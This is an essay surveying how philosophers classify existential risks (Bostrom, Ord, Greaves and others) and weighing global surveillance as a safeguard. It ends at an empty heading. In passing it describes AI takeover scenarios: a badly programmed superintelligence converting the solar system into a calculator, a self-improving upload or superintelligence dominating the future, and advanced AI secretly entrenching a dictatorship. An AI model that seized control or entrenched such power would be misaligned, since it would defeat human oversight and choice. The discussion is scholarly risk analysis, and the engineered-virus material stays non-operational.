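# Classifying existential risks, and global surveillance as a safeguard against them

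## What counts as an existential risk, and why surveillance was proposed against it

*Existential Risks*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), gave the idea of existential risk its present form. It defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction is easy to recognise, but the second part of the definition is harder to apply because it requires a view of what humanity might have become and a judgement that the loss could never be repaired. This part also covers political risks, since people could survive a catastrophe and still lose their future, for example under a worldwide dictatorship that no one can remove.

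Bostrom thought that before the middle of the twentieth century, humanity faced no significant existential risk except a very large asteroid or comet, which it could have done nothing about. The first man-made existential risk, in his view, was the test of the atomic bomb in 1945. Some people at the time feared that the explosion would set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere, and Robert Oppenheimer, who led the scientific work on the bomb, ordered a study beforehand. Physicists now know that the bomb could not have ignited the air, but Bostrom still counts the test because by "probability" he means the best estimate available at the time, and people then could not be sure. The nuclear arsenals of the Cold War were a much larger danger. He expected worse from future technologies, including engineered viruses, molecular nanotechnology (the construction of machines atom by atom) and artificial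 minds far more capable than human ones.

### Scope and intensity

Bostrom sorted risks by scope and intensity to separate these risks from ordinary ones. Scope is the number of people at risk, which can be one person, a local group, or all of humanity and its successors. Intensity is how badly the event would affect each of them, and the harm is either endurable or terminal. People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to live with it, while a terminal harm kills them or cripples them permanently. The result is a grid of six cells, shown here with Bostrom's own examples.

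| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Death |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Probability is a third dimension that applies to any cell. Other things equal, a risk deserves more attention if it is likely and if human action can change its probability.

Bostrom's "terminal" category includes harms that don't kill. For a single person, his examples include permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence, and for a people they include permanent enslavement. As with death, the victims irreversibly lose most of their chance to live the sort of life they aspire to. The bottom row of the grid covers harms to the world's population, so a form of government that imposed this loss on humanity can belong in the same cell as an asteroid. "Endurable" harms can still be serious.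 At the global level, they include moderate global warming, severe worldwide recessions and world wars fought with conventional weapons.

In the 2002 grid, the word "terminal" has to cover both how bad a harm is and how long it lasts. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) moves duration to the scope axis. Scope now has five steps: personal, local, global, affecting many generations, and affecting all or almost all future generations. Severity has three: imperceptible, endurable and crushing. An existential risk is one that would crush all or almost all future generations. The definition hardly changes, but the new grid makes it clear that a disaster does not qualify if it ruins the lives of everyone now alive but not those of their great-grandchildren.

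### Three cases on the border with global catastrophe

Global catastrophic risk is a broader category, covering any risk of very great worldwide harm, whether or not humanity could recover. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) collected expert essays on dangers ranging from natural catastrophes and nuclear war to totalitarianism. Baum (2009), reviewing the book, reports that its editors set the threshold at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. The Second World War easily passed that threshold, and extinction would too, but a count of deaths and dollars cannot determine whether a disaster is existential, because it does not measure whether humanity could recover. Three cases illustrate the difference.

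Bostrom calls a Nazi-style regime that rules the world for ten years "extremely horrible," but he classifies it as an endurable global risk rather than an existential one because humanity could eventually recover. For the peoples the regime exterminated, it would be a terminal risk at the local level.

If the same regime lasted forever, it would be an existential catastrophe, even if nothing else about it changed or it grew milder with time, because the later generations who would have rebuilt a freer world would never get the chance. The discussion site LessWrong therefore gives permanent global totalitarianism as its example of an existential risk alongside extinction.

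In its tenth year, the permanent regime might look exactly like the temporary one. To tell them apart, an observer would have to ask what could still bring the regime down, such as a revolt, a quarrel over the succession, a foreign enemy, or reform from within. The classification depends on how durable the regime is, and its cruelty is a poor guide to that. Because risk depends on what people can know at the time, a regime that fell after ten years might still have been an existential risk while it stood, if it had a real chance of lasting, in the same sense that the atomic test was a risk.

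The remaining case, a nuclear war with survivors, could be existential or not, depending on its scale and on whether the survivors rebuild. Bostrom did not consider a limited exchange, for instance between India and Pakistan, an existential risk, though it could destroy the cities hit. An all-out war would be a global catastrophe if survivors rebuilt an advanced civilization after a few centuries, but existential if their descendants never did, even though the species lived on. No evidence settles which would happen. In 2002 Bostrom was unsure that civilization would rise again after a collapse, since people may already have used up the easily reached coal, oil and minerals that a primitive society would need. By 2013 he placed the burden of proof on those who predict a permanent collapse, because one might expect survivors to rebuild eventually. He suggested possible obstacles, such as the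 loss of a critical resource, or a discovery that lets tiny groups bring down every civilization that rises.

Bostrom explains why recovery matters so much with a comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that most people see the greatest difference between peace and the 99% war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because history can go on after the smaller one. Bostrom roughly estimates how much human life extinction would prevent. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, the total is 10^18 years of human life, or about 10^16 lives of a hundred years each.

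This arithmetic is based on the assumptions that a life counts equally whenever it occurs and that adding good lives to the future makes the world better. Many philosophers reject one or both. James Lenman, whom Bostrom cites as a dissenter, argues that it hardly matters when humanity dies out, provided it does not happen too soon. Bostrom replies that other moral outlooks also give strong reasons to avoid the end of humanity, such as a duty to pass on what earlier generations left. That seems right to me, but those reasons do not justify multiplying the importance of avoiding extinction by 10^16.

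### Why trial and error fails

Societies manage most dangers by learning from experience. After a factory explodes or a ship sinks, investigators work out why, legislators change the rules, and similar accidents become rarer. Bostrom's examples of hazards that people have handled this way include car accidents, epidemics, the Chernobyl reactor and the gas leak at Bhopal in India. This method requires survivors who can learn the lesson and a later chance to apply it. An existential catastrophe would leave no such chance, so Bostrom concludes that waiting, limiting the damage and learning from it is "unworkable".

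The lack of past cases also makes it unreliable to estimate the risk in the usual way, by counting how often the event has happened. According to LessWrong, no one will ever find an existential catastrophe in their own past, however probable such catastrophes are, because anyone able to look lives in a world that escaped. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it appears. It is some evidence for natural hazards, which humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, but almost none for a technology that does not yet exist. Published estimates therefore rest on judgement. In 2002 Bostrom thought it misguided to put the chance of an eventual existential disaster below 25%. In 2013 he described 10–20% for this century as fairly typical among people who had studied the question, and added that such figures rely heavily on subjective judgement.

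The argument has a limit, which Bostrom partly concedes in a footnote. Although no one could learn from a catastrophe that ended human life, some existential dangers also have smaller versions that people can learn from. Asteroids at least a kilometre across strike the Earth about once every half a million years, while an impact that ended human life would probably take a body of 3 to 10 kilometres. The record of smaller impacts helps astronomers estimate the risk of a larger one. Laboratory accidents and false nuclear alarms can also teach something. For most of the serious risks, though, Bostrom saw no precedent at all.

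Bostrom instead recommended foresight and a willingness to act before any disaster, accepting the economic costs and moral drawbacks. Markets will not provide this on their own, because safety from extinction benefits everyone, including people not yet born, who cannot pay for it. Governments may provide it badly. Precautions against a danger that nobody has seen have to be roughly right the first time, and Bostrom warned that officials could use speculative threats to justify aggression, oppressive security agencies or the loss of civil liberties. He thought the net effect could easily be to increase existential risk.

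### The case for watching everyone, and the danger in it

Surveillance was proposed against dangers that a single person could unleash. Bostrom's main example in 2002 was a self-replicating machine the size of a bacterium that feeds on organic matter and could consume the biosphere. Nobody has built one, and the example remains speculative. A nuclear weapons programme needs rare materials and large plants, which inspectors can look for, but the replicators would need neither. Bostrom considered a case in which designs for them circulate on the internet and laboratories in many countries can soon make the equipment to build them. He argued that the technology would then spread to hostile states, hate groups and perhaps eventually "lone psychopaths", one of whom would use it.

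Bostrom also gave a biological example, based on a real experiment. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for pest control accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse it infected and half of the vaccinated ones. They published the work openly. The virus does not affect humans, but Bostrom feared that a similar change would make smallpox deadlier.

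An ordinary ban is not strict enough for dangers of this kind, because some people will still break it. A law that stops 999 of every 1,000 would-be offenders would work very well for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, since the remaining offender does little harm, but one offender is enough to cause a catastrophe with a replicator that spreads by itself. Bostrom observed that "relatively limited surveillance" is one reason why present-day governments cannot fully enforce bans. He wanted a thorough monitoring programme for the dangerous equipment, with force as a last resort against states that refused to join, and he saw a strong initial case for developing surveillance technology in general.

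That fell some way short of a call to watch every person on Earth, but the later papers come closer. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers the possibility that continued invention will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world is governed very differently. He writes that if a discovery let individuals kill hundreds of millions of people with everyday materials, a general capacity to cope would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance".

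Yet the 2002 paper also includes surveillance in its list of dangers. Bostrom writes that humanity might survive but never develop further if a religious or ecological movement came to dominate the world and used "advanced surveillance or mind-control technologies" to secure its government against revolt. He separately lists a repressive totalitarian regime that achieves advanced technology but allows only a small part of the good it could do. In a footnote to his recommendation to develop surveillance, he admits that dictatorships could use it, and compares it to hammers, which can crush skulls. He still judges it worth promoting, and hopes for the two-way transparency proposed by the writer David Brin, in which citizens can also watch the agencies that watch them.

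Bostrom's later warnings are blunter. In 2013 he wrote that coordination strong enough to monitor the whole world's population would, without adequate safeguards, create "its own very significant existential risks". In the 2019 paper he added that if a pernicious ideology captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress", though he deliberately did not fully weigh such costs there.

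The central question is whether near-total surveillance, strong global governance or the two together would prevent more existential risk than they create. These safeguards, like the risks they are meant to prevent, could have irreversible outcomes, so trial and error fails for both. A country can repeal a bad safety law after ten years, but whether anyone could dismantle a worldwide surveillance system would depend on what its operators could see and whether they would allow the attempt.

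## Classifying existential risks by their outcome

The definition of existential risk covers very different futures, including extinction and permanent dictatorship. Philosophers have published three main schemes for classifying these futures by outcome, in 2002, 2013 and 2020. A permanent, repressive, worldwide surveillance state is an existential catastrophe in all three schemes, but its category in each depends on what the author thought humanity stood to lose.

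### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

In 2002 Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes, whose names recall T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men". Three of the classes depend on the idea of posthumanity, a future stage at which technology has given people, or the minds that succeed them, capacities far beyond those of present humans.

- A bang is the extinction of intelligent life from Earth in a relatively sudden disaster, whether by accident or on purpose.
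- A crunch is a future in which human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity.
- A shriek is a posthuman future that contains only an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable.
- A whimper is a posthuman civilization that changes, gradually and irrevocably, until the things people value have vanished or almost vanished.

He listed the bangs roughly in order of how likely he thought each was to cause extinction, and offered the order as a starting point for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first and nuclear war second. The possibility that the world is a computer simulation and that someone will shut it down came third. A badly programmed superintelligence was fourth. His example is a machine that is given a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device to solve it, killing the person who asked.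 Engineered diseases followed, and natural disease, asteroids and runaway global warming were at the bottom. He left out supervolcanoes, gamma-ray bursts and the loss of biodiversity because he thought they were too unlikely to cause human extinction.

A crunch could happen because the survivors of a collapse never rebuild, because a world government stops progress, or because the remaining technical problems are too hard. Bostrom also listed "dysgenic" pressures, meaning that less intellectually able people might have more children over many generations, but he gave reasons to doubt this. IQ scores had risen dramatically over the previous century, and human evolution is so slow that other developments would overtake it. He judged a crunch much less likely than a bang and advised people not to let crunches dominate their thinking.

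His main example of a shriek starts with an upload, a human mind transferred from a brain to a computer. An upload that kept improving its own intelligence might far surpass everyone else and then prevent others from doing the same, so that the whole future reflected one person's preferences. A shriek could also come from a superintelligence with faulty goals or from a repressive world government, perhaps founded by a small group that controlled the first superintelligence. He thought shrieks had "substantial probability" but gave no figure.

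The most important whimper is a slow one, driven by competition. Minds that run on computers could copy themselves almost instantly, and competition among them might change a civilization far faster than biological evolution changes a species. Minds that spent resources on play, or on anything else that did not help them compete, would fall behind and might die out. Bostrom thought the only remedy might be a singleton, a single decision-maker at the highest level, such as a democratic world government. It could tax the fiercest competitors to protect the rest. He was content to leave the other whimper, conquest by aliens, to future generations.

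World government therefore appears in the 2002 paper both as a possible cause of a crunch or a shriek and as perhaps the only defence against a whimper. Other causes also appear in more than one class, because the classes are defined by outcome. A nuclear war, for example, is a bang if it kills everyone and a crunch if the survivors never rebuild.

### Stagnation, flawed realization and ruination

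Bostrom replaced all four classes in 2013. He used technological maturity instead of posthumanity, defining maturity as having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. "Humanity" in this scheme means intelligent life that began on Earth, whatever species it has become.

- Human extinction happens if humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity.
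- Permanent stagnation happens if humanity survives but never reaches it.
- Flawed realization happens if humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed".
- Subsequent ruination happens if humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good.

The new scheme fixed at least three weaknesses. In the 2002 scheme, a slow extinction before posthumanity had no clear place, because a bang had to be fairly sudden and a whimper required a posthuman civilization. The new scheme counts it as human extinction. The 2002 wording for shrieks also left permanence to the general definition, while the new wording includes "irremediably", which makes it explicit that nobody could feasibly fix the flaw later.

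The change from posthumanity to technological maturity matters most. A civilization is mature if it could quickly develop and use the most powerful technologies, even if it decides not to use them. People who could transform themselves but chose not to would apparently have suffered a crunch under the 2002 wording, but they have not stagnated under the 2013 wording. Someone might still argue that they had wasted their opportunities.

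Permanent stagnation has three forms. In an unrecovered collapse, humanity loses much of its present technology and never regains it. In a plateau, progress levels off far below maturity. In a recurrent collapse, civilization falls and recovers repeatedly. This requires an unusual cause that is strong enough to bring down global civilization but too weak to kill everyone. It must also recur each time people rebuild, whatever they have learned from earlier failures. Bostrom thought both cycles and plateaus become less plausible over longer periods, because something would eventually push humanity up towards maturity or down towards collapse and perhaps extinction.

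Flawed realization has two forms. In unconsummated realization, humanity acquires mature technology but uses it badly. Bostrom's example is a rich civilization of machines without consciousness, which arguably leaves nobody to enjoy the wealth. In ephemeral realization, things begin well but are bound to decay, for instance because humanity splits into rival factions after missing its last chance to form a singleton.

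He included subsequent ruination for completeness. People alive today can do little about it except help humanity reach maturity in good condition. He thought the risk might then be very low, because a civilization spread over many space colonies could survive a disaster on any one planet and would have fewer dangerous technologies left to discover.

### Extinction, collapse and dystopia

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) uses only three classes. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which he takes to mean getting locked into a bad set of futures. The classes differ in what humanity gets locked into: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilization (unrecoverable collapse), or a world where civilization is intact but in "a terrible form, with little or no value" (unrecoverable dystopia).

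Ord subdivides dystopias by how many of the people living in them want them. The encyclopedia of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, lists three types: undesired dystopias, which nobody wants; enforced dystopias, which some people want; and desired dystopias, which most people want. The enforced type is the most familiar. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is a fictional example, and North Korea is arguably a real one.

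An undesired dystopia can arise without a tyrant. The book-summary site Shortform gives the example of a race for low costs and high income that leaves most of the world on extremely low wages. Each firm may have good reason to keep up with its rivals, even if no one would have chosen the result. Bostrom described in 2013 how a desired dystopia could come about, paradoxical as that sounds. Suppose a reliable genie offers humanity any future it likes, and everyone agrees on one. They could still choose badly and end up in a world that had looked like the best available when they asked for it.

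The table shows how the schemes classify seven outcomes. Where the texts do not discuss a case directly, the entry follows from the definitions.

| Outcome | 2002 | 2013 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden extinction in the near future | Bang | Human extinction | Extinction |
| Slow extinction before advanced technology | No clear place | Human extinction | Extinction |
| Civilization collapses and never recovers | Crunch | Permanent stagnation | Unrecoverable collapse |
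| A surveillance government halts technology forever | Crunch | Permanent stagnation | Unrecoverable dystopia |
| A surveillance government reaches advanced technology and misuses it forever | Shriek | Flawed realization | Unrecoverable dystopia |
| A free and comfortable society never advances much further | Crunch | Permanent stagnation | Dystopia only if it has lost enough value |
| An advanced civilization starts well and decays | Whimper | Flawed realization if decay was inevitable, otherwise subsequent ruination | Depends on what remains |

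### One surveillance government in three schemes

In Bostrom's 2002 scheme, a world government that stays in power forever by watching everyone is a crunch if it stops progress before posthumanity and a shriek if it does its damage afterwards. The cameras, informers and prisons could be identical in both cases. If the rulers banned research for two centuries and then relented, their regime would change from a crunch to a shriek without becoming any freer.

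The choice of class matters because Bostrom gave different advice about each. He told readers to keep crunches in mind without giving them a dominant role, and to take shrieks seriously in strategic planning. Someone who classes the surveillance state as a crunch would therefore worry about it less than someone who classes it as a shriek. However, Bostrom was judging each class as a whole and did not estimate the probability of this regime in either. His scheme sorts futures by how far technology got, which is a poor guide to how a tyranny might begin or how anyone could prevent it. Schemes based on causes are better suited to those questions.

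The 2013 scheme also places the regime in more than one category. Bostrom names both permanent stagnation and flawed realization among the dangers of monitoring everyone. If the regime overthrew a free civilization that was already mature, it would be a case of subsequent ruination. Bostrom thinks plateaus tend to end eventually, but he allows that constant surveillance, combined with drugs or other ways of altering brain chemistry, might make a government impossible to overthrow.

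He defines extinction and stagnation in purely descriptive terms, while flawed realization and subsequent ruination require a judgement about value. A gentle and popular government that blocked technology forever would therefore be an existential catastrophe by definition, but a cruel one with mature technology would qualify only after someone had argued that its world was dismally flawed. That argument would be easy to make, but the scheme oddly requires it for the cruel government and not for the gentle one.

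In Ord's scheme, the regime is an unrecoverable dystopia at any level of technology, which is an improvement because the class now matches what has gone wrong. The subtypes are harder to apply to a surveillance state. People under constant observation have good reason to hide what they want, so an outsider might not be able to tell an enforced dystopia from a desired one. Rulers who could change people's wishes, through indoctrination or drugs, might even turn an enforced dystopia into a desired one without improving anyone's life.

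### The dispute over "potential"

All three schemes depend on a view of what humanity could and should become. The main objection is that words such as "potential" and "desirable" build contested values into categories that look neutral. Bostrom conceded part of this in 2002, when he wrote that nobody can tell which scenarios are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. His example was that many people now alive would like to live long enough to become posthuman. If a desirable future has to include them, then even a smooth transition that took eighty years would be a major existential risk, unless medicine or the freezing of bodies preserved them until then. He left that problem unresolved. He also pointed out that even his definition of a bang assumes that being alive is no worse than not existing.

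Bostrom replied in 2013 that many useful concepts are partly evaluative. A jar of pebbles is clearly not a democracy, but people may need to make value judgements to decide whether a particular state is one. Similarly, almost everyone would agree that a few miserable survivors in a ruined ecosystem, surrounded by powerful technology they do not use, would be a dismal end for humanity if nothing reversed it. This reply is fair for clear cases but weaker for technological maturity. Bostrom defines maturity descriptively, but his reason for choosing it involves values, since he chose it because mature technology could produce enormous numbers of long and fulfilling lives. Someone who doubts that humanity ought to pursue those lives has little reason to call a free and comfortable plateau a catastrophe.

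In *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, Schuster and Woods argue that Bostrom recognises only two main kinds of existential risk, extinction and anything that keeps humanity from a transhuman condition. They say that scholars who accept his definition come to treat a glorious posthuman future as an obligation. They also object that he excludes genocide, which he classed as a local harm. They argue that genocide fits his own words about permanently curtailing humanity's potential, because those who commit it seek to permanently change which ways of being human may exist.

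Bostrom's later argument for keeping options open is the best answer to the charge about obligation, because it does not require anyone to become posthuman. He accepts that people may be badly mistaken about their ultimate aims. If so, they have reason to preserve, and preferably improve, their ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it, and extinction or a permanent tyranny would destroy that ability. He also quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who describes humanity's future as a shared project of seeking justice and knowledge, carrying on artistic and cultural traditions, and giving children and grandchildren lives of their own.

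The answer gives good reasons to fear a regime that closes off choices, but much weaker reasons to count it as a failure if free people decline, generation after generation, to seek near-maximal control over nature. On genocide, Bostrom can reply that his scheme measures how much of humanity a disaster affects, and that he never called smaller atrocities acceptable. Schuster and Woods still identify a real danger. A world government that permanently decided which peoples could exist would be an existential catastrophe under any of the three schemes, even if most of humanity survived and technology kept advancing.

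An essay published by IEET, a transhumanist think tank, calls Bostrom's conception of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because he treats risk as a threat. A review of Ord's book in the journal IGJR objects that humanity is a collection of people with conflicting values. It adds that humanity's potential includes a great capacity for inflicting pain, as its wars and its killing of billions of animals each year already show. Ord responds to the worry about animals in a passage quoted in the post *Are existential risks just about humanity*, saying that his focus on humanity does not exclude the value of animals or the environment, but this does not answer the objection about conflicting values.

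### Measuring the loss by expected value

Potential raises another difficulty, about probability. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) illustrates it with two surveillance regimes. In the first, a totalitarian government takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. If only extinction counted, the eruption would be the existential catastrophe, although the takeover had done most of the damage. Bostrom's definition correctly puts the catastrophe at the takeover.

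In the second example, humanity has a slight chance of escape, so it is unclear whether the takeover meets Bostrom's definition. It still seems to be an existential catastrophe, because people have the same reasons to prevent it as in the first example. But if humanity does escape and recover, the loss was not permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability.

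Suppose, for illustration, that humanity's future has an expected value of 100 before the takeover, and that a future spent under the regime is worth 0. If people have a 10% chance of escaping and regaining everything, the takeover cuts the expected value from 100 to 10. If the last escape route later closes, the value falls from 10 to 0, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord would count as a second existential catastrophe. If people escape instead, the value rises back to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such a gain an existential eucatastrophe, borrowing "eucatastrophe" from J. R. R. Tolkien, who used it for a sudden turn for the better.

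Greaves (2023) argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that "potential", properly understood, amounts to expected value. Hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible, so if potential meant the value of the best future still possible, even a dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling would destroy none of it. If potential meant the value to expect if humanity acted as well as it could, it would ignore the futures that cause concern, such as a permanent dictatorship, because in those futures humanity acts badly.

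She makes the expected-value test exact. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E(V if C) > α × [E(V) − E(V if X)]

where E(V) is the expected value before the event, X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is a large fraction. The event must destroy more than that fraction of what extinction would destroy. Greaves thinks that 90% or 50% would be a reasonable choice for α, and the choice can matter. If extinction has a value of 0, the invented takeover passes the test at 50% but just fails at 90%, because it destroys exactly 90% of the value. If life under the regime were worse than nonexistence, the takeover could do more damage than extinction, so the test also takes account of humanity's capacity to inflict pain.

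Greaves prefers to interpret "if C" as asking what an event would cause rather than what it would reveal. She imagines a dictatorship that advanced AI has secretly made permanent, while the population still reasonably hopes to overthrow it. When the people learn the truth, their expectations for the future fall sharply, so a simple calculation based on those expectations would count the discovery as the catastrophe. The causal interpretation correctly identifies the takeover as the catastrophe.

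Her preferred definition also requires the loss to be permanent, meaning that expected welfare is lower across the whole of humanity's future. This excludes an imaginary case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of tortured people within one century and life then returns to normal. A regime with a small chance of falling can still qualify, because people at the time of the takeover should expect the damage to last.

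This approach suits the question of global surveillance better than the older wording does. A regime can count as an existential danger without proof that it could never fall, and anything that makes recovery less likely adds to the expected loss. A post from inside the field, *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, makes the related complaint that the standard vocabulary has entrenched early rules of thumb and drawn people away from expected-value analysis.

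A definition based on expected value does not settle disagreements about what is valuable, since Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "value" for whatever people care about and want in the world. Greaves considers whether a purely descriptive definition would be better and is unconvinced. The only one available covers extinction alone, and people disagree about how bad extinction would be. Some approaches to population ethics, and views that give a very strong priority to reducing suffering, imply that it would be much less bad than Bostrom's arithmetic suggests. Others think the end of humanity would be a net benefit because of what humans do to other species. For all these people, extinction is the wrong measure of existential catastrophe, but Greaves expects that they would still recognise a technologically enabled totalitarian takeover as one. If she is right, people disagree less about how bad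 permanent tyranny would be than about how bad extinction would be, and anyone who would accept a serious risk of tyranny to prevent extinction is relying on the more controversial judgement.

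## Classifying existential risks by cause and by weakness

All three outcome schemes put an asteroid that kills everyone in the same class as an engineered virus that kills everyone. The measures that would prevent them are almost entirely different, since a telescope that detects asteroids can't stop a terrorist from releasing a virus. Assessing what surveillance could achieve therefore requires sorting catastrophes by how they start, how they spread and why people fail to stop them. Researchers have published several schemes that do this since 2018. They are easiest to compare when applied to the same case, in which a small group engineers a deadly, contagious virus and releases it to start a pandemic.

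### Who starts it, and whether they mean to

The simplest division separates natural risks, such as asteroids, from risks that people create. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) divide the human-made risks further by how many people it takes to cause the harm and whether those people foresee or intend it.

| | Few people | Many people |
|---|---|---|
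| They do not foresee the harm | Unseen risk: a new technology has an effect nobody expected | Latent risk: people burned fossil fuels for decades before they understood the effect on the climate |
| They foresee the harm but do not want it | Accident risk: a pathogen escapes from a laboratory | Commons risk: countries understand global warming but fail to act together |
| They intend the harm | Malicious risk: an extreme act of terrorism | Conflict risk: war or genocide |

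They put the boundary between "few" and "many" at roughly 100,000 to a million people. The exact number rarely matters, because most plausible risks require either far fewer people, such as one person or a military unit, or far more, such as the population of a major power.

The engineered pandemic is a malicious risk. The same virus would be an accident risk if careful researchers made it and it escaped, and a conflict risk if two countries used it against each other in a war. The disease would be the same in all three cases, but the preventive measures differ. Against malice, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest combating extremism and restricting access to dangerous information. Against accidents, they suggest failsafe designs, strict routines, insurance that makes organisations bear the expected cost of their mistakes, and sometimes giving up a technology.

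Surveillance is most likely to work against malice, because terrorists have to plan and gather what they need, and someone might notice. A careless technician shows no bad intent, so an observer would have to know the safety rules and notice when the technician broke them. Unseen risks are even harder to detect. Anyone watching the Australian researchers who accidentally made a lethal mousepox virus would have seen ordinary pest-control research.

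The possibility of being found at fault discourages people from dangerous activities, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that it often leads them to conceal problems as well. A monitoring system meant to catch culprits might therefore deter some of the honest reports that would have made a laboratory safer.

Even the distinction between natural and human-made risks is not entirely clear. An asteroid is natural, but a full explanation of how one killed everyone would have to include why nobody had found and deflected it.

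### Which systems fail, and how the failure spreads

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) breaks a catastrophe into three parts: the critical system that fails, the way the failure spreads around the world, and the reason people did not prevent or limit it. A system is critical if disturbing it beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. The paper sorts these systems into seven groups, ranging from the physical conditions for life, through cells and organs, to ecosystems and technology-dependent systems such as food supply and health care.

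Failures spread in three ways. Winds and ocean currents carry dust and toxins. Human networks carry passengers, goods and data. Replicators, such as germs, computer worms and ideologies, copy themselves. Failures of prevention can occur in individuals, between people, within institutions, or above the level of any single institution, such as when countries cannot agree on who should pay.

Avin and colleagues give the example of an asteroid that nobody has the technology to deflect. Its impact throws up dust that spreads through the atmosphere and blocks sunlight for long enough to ruin the food supply. A very large volcanic eruption or a nuclear war could ruin harvests in the same way. Food production that does not depend on sunlight would therefore help after all three disasters, although nuclear war is deliberate and the other two are natural. Someone who classified risks only by cause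 could easily miss this.

In the engineered pandemic, the virus attacks the human body, copies itself, and spreads faster because people fly. Avin and colleagues worked through how prevention could fail in the accidental release of a pathogen, though they did not draw up a full table of prevention failures. A scientist might lack skill or misjudge the danger. A laboratory might have too few staff or reward the wrong behaviour, and the bodies overseeing it might fail to monitor it or enforce the rules. For a deliberate release, one could add a colleague who noticed something odd and kept quiet, or a supplier who asked no questions.

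Avin and colleagues also mapped six countermeasures onto the critical systems. Two of them bear directly on the pandemic: limiting human contact while the disease spreads, and restricting the diffusion of risky technologies. Limiting contact and looking for outbreaks both work regardless of who released the virus. Avin and colleagues give underinvestment in veterinary surveillance, the monitoring of disease in animals, as one example of a prevention failure. The people who do this kind of surveillance are looking for pathogens and don't need to know anyone's politics.

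Before the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant, Japan's nuclear regulators were also responsible for promoting nuclear power, and people moved back and forth between the regulator and the industry. An agency that monitored the whole world could also have conflicts of interest.

### Three chances to stop a catastrophe

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues are more interested in when people can intervene. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive and recover if it does. A risk has to get through all three layers to cause extinction, so its probability is

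p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that the catastrophe starts, g is the probability that it then becomes global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe then leads to extinction.

Suppose, for illustration, that an engineered pandemic has a 10% chance of starting this century, a 20% chance of becoming a global catastrophe if it starts, and a 1% chance of ending humanity if it becomes a global catastrophe. The probability of extinction is then 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.01, or 1 in 5,000. Halving any of the three factors reduces it to 1 in 10,000. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which factor is easiest to halve, and then halve again. Because the easiest improvements to each factor run out, a large enough budget should usually be divided among all three.

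Suppose further that half of the 10% comes from deliberate releases and half from laboratory accidents. Surveillance that stopped every terrorist but no accidents would halve c. Faster vaccine production that halved g would reduce the risk of extinction by the same amount and would also help against natural pandemics. This comparison overstates the benefit of faster vaccine production if terrorists would choose viruses that are especially hard to contain, which seems likely. Even so, perfect surveillance could leave much of the risk in place.

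How much a response can achieve depends on how the harm grows. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call a pandemic a "cascading" risk because it grows in many moderate steps, which gives people time to act. Early action helps much more than late action when cases grow exponentially, though a long incubation period can hide the danger until the virus is everywhere. An asteroid strike is a "large" risk because it is already global when the damage begins. Nuclear war is a "leverage" risk because a few people can use a system built to concentrate power to cause enormous destruction in one step.

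In the last phase, the pandemic is a "vector" risk, meaning that people carry the harm, so isolated communities and sealed shelters might escape it. The researcher Nick Beckstead has argued that new shelters would add little protection, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide some of it. If the terrorists also hunted down the survivors, the last phase would become an "agency" risk, and a shelter whose location they knew would be much less useful.

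These layers help show when universal surveillance would be most valuable. For a large asteroid, g is already close to 100% and little can be done to lower it, so money spent on response would be wasted. If someone invented a weapon that spread too fast for any response and reached everyone, g and e would both be close to 100%, and prevention would be the only layer left. Some of the technologies in Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis are roughly like this. His threshold of civilizational devastation is also much lower than extinction, so a safeguard that only keeps a remnant of humanity alive would not prevent it. An engineered virus is a less clear case, because quarantine and vaccines might still work.

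The scheme of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues covers only extinction, which is a serious gap when assessing surveillance. A permanent tyranny that kept its subjects alive would fit only if it led to extinction, perhaps centuries later, by making society too rigid to adapt to new circumstances. The scheme of Avin and colleagues has a similar gap, since a tyranny could leave food, health care and the climate in good order. Both schemes are much better for working out what surveillance could prevent than what it could cause. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do name bad global governance as an underlying risk factor, which is something that weakens the defences against many dangers without killing everyone itself.

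### Weaknesses and "boring apocalypses"

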